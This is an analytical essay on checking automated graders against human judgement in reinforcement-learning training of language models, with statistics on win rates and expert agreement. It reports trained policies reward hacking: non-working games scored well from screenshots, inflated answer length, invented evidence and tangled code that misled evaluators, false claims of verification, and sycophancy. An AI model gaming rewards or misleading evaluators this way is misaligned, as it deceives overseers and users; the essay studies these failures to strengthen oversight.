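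Automated graders can give much higher scores than people do. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models trained to write slides and interactive web pages for lessons, using a grader that combines a vision-language model's ratings with automatic tests. On 128 web pages, the grader's scores averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings averaged 0.25. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75.

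The developers had already made the grader much stricter. Under its earlier instructions, it gave one model's web pages an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness. After they added a description of what each score means, the average fell to 3.54. On the 128 rated web pages, the full grader's rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. Changing a grader's instructions can evidently change its scores a lot without much effect on how it ranks the pages, so a team can't interpret a grade of 0.54 without human ratings.

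Even the correlation is probably less reassuring than it looks. The sample contained eight attempts at each of eight lesson briefs from a small, weak model and a large, strong one. A grader can get a good correlation on such a sample partly by telling the weak model's web pages from the strong one's, but training requires it to rank one model's attempts at the same brief. Frick and colleagues found that how well a grader ranked whole models barely predicted how well it worked in training, and *CogEvol* gives no separate correlation for attempts by the same model.

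### A flaw that screenshots could not show

An earlier version of the CogEvol grader judged interactive web pages mostly from screenshots, and the policy learned to make educational games that looked attractive but didn't work. The developers then added a program that opens each page in a browser, operates the controls and gives a score of zero if nothing responds. Training the larger model against the old grader had lowered its score on games by 36 points on the new measure but only about 10 on the old one.

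Human testers found 6 of 24 interactive web pages from the earlier model unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the model trained after the change. All eight games in the later test were playable. The prompts differed between the two rounds, and if the models were equally good, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The browser program provides much stronger evidence because it ran on 500 web pages for each model.

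The testers were more useful for finding faults that the grader ignored. Some web pages mixed two languages, and others had overlapping elements. These problems persisted in the new version because the reward didn't discourage them. A human check too small to measure an improvement precisely may still show what the next version of the grader should cover.

### A case where the direction was wrong

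Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO against four different graders. These were a conventional reward model of similar size; PrefBERT, a much smaller model that compares an answer with a reference; and ROUGE and BERTScore, older metrics that also measure similarity to a reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of the test prompts on the same scale, without knowing which model had written them.

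| Grader used in training | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting model)* | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Conventional reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the conventional reward model the best of the four, but the researchers rated it the worst, and clearly worse than the starting model. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 for the starting model, and were already reaching the maximum length after 60 updates. Both the reward model and GPT-4 apparently gave higher scores to long answers, so a developer who used GPT-4 to check the reward model would have concluded that training had improved the policy, even though people judged that it had become worse.

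Li and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 otherwise ranked the models similarly. But a developer usually wants to know whether training improved the starting model, and people and GPT-4 also differed on this for the policies trained with ROUGE and BERTScore. GPT-4 rated both policies below the starting model, while people rated them about the same or slightly higher. These differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but PrefBERT is the only one of the four graders for which people and GPT-4 clearly agree on whether training improved the model.

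The human data also have problems. The researchers ranked the answers as well as rating them, and the overall win rates from the rankings put the long-winded policy slightly above the starting model, while the ratings put it below. The raters had also developed PrefBERT, and the policy trained with it did best among the small models. They didn't know which model had written each answer, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. Given the length of its answers and the size of the drop in its ratings, the long-winded policy probably did get worse, though perhaps by less than the ratings suggest.

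### How much these checks can support

The results fit the view that automated graders usually get the direction of a difference right. GPT-4 and people both preferred Llama 2 to ChatGPT, though by different margins. The four judges agreed with people about Weng and colleagues' policy, and the judge in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues ranked responses as well as a person could. Li and colleagues' long-winded policy is an exception, but its cause is familiar and a word count would have revealed it. If this pattern is typical, a developer can rely on an automated judge for most decisions during a run and save human evaluation for important ones, as Meta did.

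The human checks behind this view are mostly small, and most took place after training had ended.

| Check | What people judged | Who they were | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 12,190 pairs of answers | visitors to a public website | after training |
| Li and colleagues | answers to 150 prompts | four of the researchers | after training |
| Weng and colleagues | 150 pairs of answers | three non-experts | after training |
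| Eshuijs and colleagues | 150 responses | the three researchers | various steps, to validate the judge |
| *CogEvol*, hand tests | 54 web pages | internal testers | two versions of the model |

Comparing the finished policy with the starting model can't show whether training went on too long. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, people's preference fell gradually after its peak, so a policy could be past its best and still beat the starting model. After about 800 updates, Weng and colleagues' policy won far more comparisons than it lost, but the checkpoint after 400 might have won even more. None of the five studies in the table had people compare successive checkpoints from one run, which a team would need to decide when to stop. The agreement on direction therefore comes mostly from cases where the policy had improved a great deal, and much less from late in a run, when the proxy reward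 and real quality are most likely to diverge.

Frick and colleagues' experiment is also the largest of these checks and the least favourable to automated graders. Four of their nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect, and a developer who relied on the standard benchmark could easily have chosen one of the four. The experiment also shows that a check can be large. A website with enough visitors collected about 2,000 votes per model in under a week. That gave a margin of error equivalent to roughly 1.5 percentage points of win rate, whereas the margin with 150 pairs can be as much as 8 points.

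Website visitors and researchers outside their own field can tell whether an answer is clear, complete or too long, but they often can't tell whether a medical or scientific claim in it is true, and collecting more votes doesn't make them better informed. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers relied on a shortcut even when judging summaries of a single article that they had in front of them. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's errors harder for people to detect. If so, people and automated graders could agree on the direction of change and both be wrong.

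## Tests of the human judges themselves

Researchers can test how well people judge by comparing their choices with answers known to be right or wrong. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Defines "Best"?*, using past votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). On mathematics prompts where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

Mistakes at this rate do limited harm if they fall at random. Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems, its baseline solves 50%, and their errors are independent. The policy alone is right on 30% of problems, and the baseline alone on 20%. If people split evenly on the other half, perfect judges would give the policy a win rate of 55%, while judges who are right 74% of the time would give it 52.4%. The policy would still win, but with about half the lead.

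Some votes carry almost no information. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

Mistakes that depend on how an answer looks are more dangerous, because a policy can learn to cause them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated what drives votes on the same website from about 115,000 comparisons. An LLM judge scored the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than any other attribute, but a response with a perfect score would beat an otherwise identical one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time. Errors in the accuracy scores may explain part of the weak effect, since a second judge put only 81% of responses in the same broad band (low, middle or high). Length and formatting also affected votes,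 and users differed widely in what they liked.

People mark down faults they can see. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a mismatch between an answer's citations and its reference list lowered its win rate by about 10 points. A false claim with a citation that looks correct takes much more work to catch.

### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a policy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make people worse at judging it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both now several generations old, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training without telling them which were which.

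In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own.

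For the reading task, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests for that problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

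| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. A team that used these evaluators as its main measure of progress would have recorded clear improvement each time. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than random guessing would have been.

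The evaluators were at least as diligent with the trained policy's outputs as with the starting model's. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Their comments suggest that the trained policy's errors were harder to spot. The starting model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant text, while the trained policy argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were also harder to read. For one problem, an evaluator spotted a missing condition in the starting model's clearly written program, which passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests. The trained policy's tangled program passed only 32.6% of them, but it passed all three tests that an evaluator wrote for it.

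Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies with a perfect reward, based on the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew much less than with the flawed rewards. But approval rose only slightly or even fell, so evaluators missed a real improvement here, as well as seeing false ones elsewhere. On the reading task, the policy had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often chose "unsure".

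### What critics found in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of the effect to faults in the training set-up. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The policy usually could not work out the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

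Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. This time they used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they showed the full passage to both the policy and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write in a LessWrong version of the critique that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

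That version includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that popular training software often cuts inputs this way, and that a grader without the passage simulates people who don't have time to check long sources. The second argument is better, but it overstates the similarity. A person in a hurry can still search the passage for a quotation, and the study's own evaluators had the passage.

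The three-minute time limit was also arguably too short. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it. Even before training, they were wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study never varied the limit, so it can't show how many of the mistakes more time would have prevented. However, plenty of real evaluation is just as hurried. Visitors to a public website, for example, may spend only a minute on a vote.

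The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches policies to mislead people, especially on the reading task, but it weakens the evidence about the judges much less. People accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with persuasive arguments, regardless of how the policy had learned to write the arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how well people judge a policy trained with the corrected code. A policy that fools a grader also may not fool a person, as Liu and colleagues' experiment showed with its deceptive policy.

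### Confident wording and first impressions

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

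The three researchers then instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers who rated the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. A team that relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the model less accurate.

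Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that confidence impresses people or that better answers sound more confident. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence than this correlation because they changed the tone on purpose. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

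Asking raters directly about errors did not remove the influence of first impressions. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters gave these answers lower scores more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, though moving an answer to a different prompt can't introduce either. Raters seem to have first decided that an answer was bad and then found reasons for that judgment.

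### Which biases people and graders share

Reward models learn from people's choices, so they can pick up people's biases along with their good judgement. The best-known example is a preference for longer answers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their tests. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily picked up a preference for length from the training data.

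Such preferences are hard to separate in ordinary votes, because longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by changing one feature at a time. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to have more of it. They then had the results rewritten without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was preferred.

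The *skew* of a judge is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers that version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs on which the automated judge and the human majority differ. If $h_i$ records the human majority's choice in the same way, it is

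$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Suppose there are ten pairs. People prefer the flattering version in pairs 1 to 5, and a grader prefers it in pairs 4 to 8. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on six pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 60%.

People and the automated graders both preferred lists. The automated judges chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15%. People mostly did not share the graders' preference for jargon and vagueness, and the reward models differed from them on more than half of the pairs for each feature. The reward models may have developed their strong preference for jargon by exaggerating a slight one in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists.

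LLM judges preferred the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but still differed from them on about 40% of pairs. The human raters would neither have rewarded nor punished added flattery on average, so they would have given little warning of a policy like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

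With 100 pairs per feature, each of these percentages could be off by up to ten points. A shared preference also isn't necessarily a mistake, because a list can be easier to read, and votes alone may not show whether it is one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government website where people compare chatbots, notes that an earlier attempt to adjust a ranking for style could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

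Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the better answer beat one with an added fault. Miscalibration fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy, where the reward models had started out no more biased than people. Miscalibration is measured against people's majority verdict, so it is zero if a grader and people make the same mistake on every pair.

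### How human evaluation can confirm a grader's mistake

The false assurance example shows why biases shared by the grader and human judges are the most dangerous kind. Claiming that an answer is complete and verified raised the grade by 3 points and lowered quality by 1, so the grader's bias towards the claim was 4 points. Suppose the claim also impresses people somewhat, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The table compares outputs identical except for the claim.

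| People's bias towards the claim | Change in quality as people perceive it | Win rate of the output with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | +1 | 73% |

If people have no bias, human evaluation easily detects the fault. If their bias is 1 point, it detects nothing, and if their bias is larger, it favours the worse output. That 1-point threshold is only a quarter of the grader's bias.

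Collecting more votes doesn't correct the bias. With a bias of 1.5, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 narrows the margin of error from nearly 10 points to 1, but the win rate stays at about 62%, so the team becomes more confident in a wrong result.

Human evaluation should therefore be good at catching reward hacking that relies on jargon, vagueness or extreme length, which graders tend to overvalue more than people do. It is a weak check on confident errors and invented evidence, which careful readers with limited time also overvalue. Careful instructions won't remove all of these tendencies. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the data from the French website, attributes many of them to ordinary human judgement rather than labelling errors.

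### More time, experts and better questions

The reading benchmark offers some evidence that time helps. Its answer key comes from groups of three to five people who worked on each question without a time limit. Without a limit, each judge might spend 15 minutes reading a passage of that length instead of three, so a team with a fixed budget could check only about a fifth as many outputs. Extra effort helps less when the method doesn't work. The programmers in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues wrote more tests for the trained policy's programs and still made more mistakes.

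Subject experts know more and can check claims faster. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, although the researchers knew what to look for. But the programmers who accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs were also experienced in the language, so expertise alone may not be enough when a policy's errors are hard to see. Experts can also disagree, and readers often can't tell how much. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most major papers on RLHF gave no statistics on agreement between raters.

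A reference answer turns a difficult judgement into an easier comparison. The programming benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, while evaluators wrote only a handful. If they could have run the full set, they would not have needed to guess. For open-ended work, an expert can list the facts that a correct answer must contain, but checking against that list, as with a rubric, won't catch false claims about anything else. The best evidence for reference answers comes from automated judges. In the audit of solar-cell questions, for example, an automated judge ranked systems far better with the reference than without it. How much reference answers help people judge a trained policy is largely untested.

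Another remedy is to ask about correctness and preference separately. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged one type of AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4%. People can evidently prefer an answer without rating it higher on everything else. But the halo effect in Hosking and colleagues' study shows that a separate question doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, and *Too Good to Be Real?* warns that asking both questions on one screen may let the first influence the second. A safer design would have different people answer each question and would show those checking correctness a list of the answer's claims instead of its confident prose.

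### Critiques written by AI

If people lack the time to find a policy's mistakes, another model could look for them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for the volunteers who rate fact-checking notes on social media. An AI tool would point out fabricated evidence and help the volunteers check claims, so that they don't rate a note by how persuasive it sounds. AI safety researchers call this kind of help *scalable oversight*.

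There is little evidence on how well AI-written critiques, debates between models and similar aids help human judges catch misleading outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that most tests of these aids had not used subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people most need help with.

Experience from scientific peer review suggests that AI assistance has both benefits and drawbacks. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that provided AI-written reviews alongside human ones. In 320 written comments, people praised the AI reviews as thorough and useful, but complained that they were long, created extra work and sometimes misread the papers. With similar critiques, a rater who has only ten minutes could spend most of that time checking the critique.

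Critiques can also make raters agree for the wrong reason. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring on the shared critique is a plausible explanation for the narrower range, though four ratings are too few to establish the cause. If raters do anchor this way, several of them would provide little more information than one, as with a panel of model judges that all miss the same cases. If the critic also makes the same mistakes as the training grader, people who follow its advice will repeat those mistakes in their own verdicts.

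The risk is probably smaller if the assistant supplies evidence that a person can check quickly, such as an input that makes a program fail or the passage that contradicts a quotation. A team could also record each rater's verdict before and after the critique, and include some outputs with known faults and some misleading critiques. This would show whether the critiques made raters more accurate or just more likely to agree with the assistant.

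### Raters who use AI themselves

Human evaluation is an independent check only if people do the judging. On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in their work (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses, as Cox described eight days earlier in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026).

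One contractor told Cox that people were using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The rules ban AI use, and Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, said it removes anyone it catches. Enforcement relies heavily on reviewers noticing signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. An internal document instructs them not to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable.

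The report relies on accounts from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it can't show how common the practice is. It also concerns work meant to improve models, and gives no evidence that AI-written verdicts affected any particular evaluation. But the problem extends beyond one company and one year. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had to remove programmers who submitted answers in the style of ChatGPT, and they disabled copying in their software to make this harder. They hired 20 people for the programming task and dismissed 10 for cheating or carelessness.

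Even a modest share of AI-written verdicts can change a result. Suppose that people prefer a new policy in 45% of comparisons, while an LLM judge with the same biases as the training grader prefers it in 75%. If raters secretly hand 20% of their comparisons to that judge, the measured win rate is

$$0.8 \times 45\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 51\%$$

and a policy that people like less than the old one appears slightly better. The raters' agreement with the automated grader would rise at the same time, which a team might take as proof that the grader works.

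A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Random choices pull a measured win rate towards 50%, and deliberately bad ones pull it further. If a tenth of raters always chose the worse output, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58%. A team can catch both habits with comparisons that have an obvious right answer, but these won't catch a rater who copies a capable model's verdicts, because the model will usually get them right too. To detect copying, the team needs test cases on which careful people and LLM judges are known to disagree, or needs to watch some of its raters work.

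## How often expert judges agree, and how many comparisons a check needs

Hiring professionals and giving them enough time prevents many rushed or uninformed verdicts. The judges will still disagree quite often, and the more they disagree, the more comparisons a team needs before it can trust a result. The most detailed public figures on this come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's test of professional work of the same name.

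The public part of the test has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, from nurses to film editors. A professional wrote each task from their own work and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a report or spreadsheet. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

### How the experts judged

Each model attempted every task three times. Three people from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable, which gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The judges saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and wrote down their reasons. A comparison took over an hour on average.

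Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about a tenth of the people who applied to be judges. They required at least four years of full-time experience, gave applicants a questionnaire about their occupation, and paid judges at least $40 an hour. None of the researchers acted as judges, whereas researchers rated the outputs themselves in several of the smaller checks on trained policies.

The blinding was imperfect. Claude models often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with an opinion about AI-written work could probably guess which deliverable came from a model.

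### What 71% agreement means

A verdict $H$ is 1 if the judge prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the judge prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judges is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

Two identical verdicts score 1, two opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. If two experts call an output a win and a third calls it a tie, the three pairs of verdicts score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average to 67% agreement.

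By this measure, experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 that compares the same two deliverables using an expert-written rubric, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably, for example because they required internet access.

The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because two judges who guessed would agree 50% of the time if verdicts split evenly and nobody chose "tie". The experts were about 21 points above that level and the grader about 16.

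A simple model turns these rates into accuracy. Suppose that there are no ties, that one deliverable in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 71% then means that each expert is right 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time is right only 74% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, so a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. If the experts share a bias, they agree more often without being more accurate, and 82% overstates their accuracy.

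On HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians answered a narrower question, whether an output met one particular criterion. OpenAI scored its grader, GPT-4.1, and individual physicians by how well their labels matched those of other physicians, and GPT-4.1 beat the average physician in five of the seven themes. The two benchmarks use different statistics, so their agreement levels can't be compared, but it makes sense that a grader does relatively better on one yes-or-no question than on a whole deliverable, where a judge also has to decide how much each quality matters.

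### Why agreement falls as models improve

In GDPval, both agreement rates were highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak models' deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. A low win rate raises agreement even if the judges have no skill. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in about 12.5% of comparisons. Two judges who picked it at random at that rate would agree with each other 78% of the time, and a grader that always chose the professional's work would agree with the experts about 87% of the time, ignoring ties.

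Average agreement across weak and strong models therefore overstates how well judges can distinguish outputs of similar quality. A developer comparing two checkpoints from the same run should expect less than 71% agreement.

The automated grader also agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own outputs. A developer that grades its policy with a model from the same family faces the same risk, so an agreement rate measured on other companies' models may overstate how often the grader agrees with experts on that policy's outputs.

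### How many comparisons a check needs

The usual standard for planning a test has two parts. If the policy is no better or worse than the baseline, the test should wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time (the significance level). If the policy has the win rate $p$ that the team hopes to detect, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time (the power). The number of comparisons needed to tell $p$ from 50% is then about

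$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The number of comparisons needed depends on the square of the win rate's difference from 50%, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900.

These numbers apply if the team wants to know how often experts prefer the policy. If it wants to know how often the policy's output really is better, it also has to allow for the experts' mistakes. With experts who are right 82% of the time, a policy that is better on 55% of prompts wins

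$$0.82 \times 55\% + 0.18 \times 45\% \approx 53.2\%$$

of comparisons, because random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%.

| Share of prompts on which the policy is better | Comparisons needed with perfect judges | Comparisons needed if judges agree 71% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 460 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 11,700 |

Under this model, disagreement multiplies the number of comparisons a check needs by about $1/(2A-1)$, where $A$ is the agreement rate. The factor is 2.4 when $A$ is 71% and 5 when it is 60%. As a policy gets closer to its baseline, a check needs more comparisons because the difference to detect shrinks and the judges probably agree less.

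The model leaves out ties, which GDPval allows. GDPval counts a tie as half an agreement with either side, so its 71% agreement rate doesn't mean that 71% of verdicts were identical. Ties can also reduce the number of comparisons a check needs, because scores vary less when a tie counts as half a win. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, the 780 comparisons needed for a 55% win rate fall to about 630.

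The assumption of a constant error rate is also wrong. If experts erred on 18% of all pairs, no model could win less than 18% of the time, yet GPT-4o won about 12.5%. So experts must be making fewer mistakes when one deliverable is clearly worse, and they probably make more when the two are close.

If each comparison takes an hour, 1,900 comparisons would take one expert nearly a year of full-time work and cost at least $76,000 at GDPval's minimum rate. Many of the checks researchers run are far smaller. A test with 150 pairs, like the one by Weng and colleagues, reliably detects only win rates of 61% or more, so it would usually miss the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints.

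### More outputs or more judges

A team can spend its budget on new pairs of outputs or on extra verdicts for the same pairs. Suppose again that each expert is right 82% of the time. A majority vote of three experts is right 92% of the time, so the team would need only about 1,120 pairs to detect a policy that is better on 55% of prompts. But that takes about 3,360 verdicts, compared with 1,900 if one expert judges each pair. New pairs are the better use of money as long as the team has enough prompts. The team still needs more than one expert to judge some of the pairs so that it can measure how often its judges agree.

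GDPval had a fixed set of 220 tasks, so it collected nine verdicts on each. These verdicts overlap in what they measure. If a task happens to suit a model, all three of its attempts are likely to do well, and three judges of the same attempt tend to agree. The 1,980 comparisons are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1980}{1 + 2\rho_{\text{output}} + 6\rho_{\text{task}}}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho_{\text{output}}$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same output, and $\rho_{\text{task}}$ the correlation between verdicts on different outputs for the same task. Each verdict shares its output with two others and its task with six more. If verdicts are two-way and split evenly, an agreement rate of 70.8% corresponds to a $\rho_{\text{output}}$ of $2A - 1 = 0.42$. The other correlation should lie somewhere between 0 and 0.42, which makes the 1,980 comparisons worth between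 460 and 1,080 independent ones. The margin of error is then 3 to 4.6 points, and not the 2.2 points that the raw count suggests.

### When the comparison baseline stops informing

In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. The 2026 *GDPval* conference poster gives about 74% for the best model in updated results. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI recommends for harder questions, scored slightly lower than the ordinary version, at 82.3%. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

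These figures count a tie as a full win, although the public leaderboard also gives a plain win rate, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. When ties count as wins, a model that is only level with the professionals can score above 50%. For example, a model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% scores 60%.

Further progress is also harder to see when the win rate is already high. The table shows how much a 50-point Elo improvement raises the win rate from different starting points.

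| Win rate before | Win rate after a 50-point gain | Comparisons needed to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 390 |
| 75% | 80.0% | 560 |
| 85% | 88.3% | 860 |
| 95% | 96.2% | 2,400 |

The number of comparisons needed rises slowly at first. A check at GPT-5.5's level needs about twice as many as one at 50%, while a check at 95% needs six times as many. The table's figures also hold only if the team already knows the old win rate precisely. If the baseline is the previous version of the policy, that rate is 50% by definition. But the team has to measure a 95% win rate against an older baseline in a separate test, and would then need about 4,600 comparisons for each version.

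Confirming the difference between OpenAI's two models would take far fewer comparisons if judges compared them directly. If ties count as wins, the difference between 84.9% and 83.0% corresponds to about 25 Elo points. Confirming that difference by comparing each model with professionals would take about 5,900 independent comparisons per model. Judges who compared the two models' deliverables directly should prefer GPT-5.5's about 53.5% of the time, and confirming that would take about 1,600 comparisons in all.

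Rare mistakes by judges make a very high win rate even harder to interpret. At 95%, the policy loses only 5 comparisons in 100. If judges misread or mix up the deliverables in 2 of every 100, those mistakes account for a large part of the losses, and improving the policy can't remove them.

### Replacing the baseline

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because they could replace the professionals' deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. A baseline that wins about half the time, such as the previous version of the policy, is statistically better, but a win rate against it doesn't show how the policy compares with a professional.

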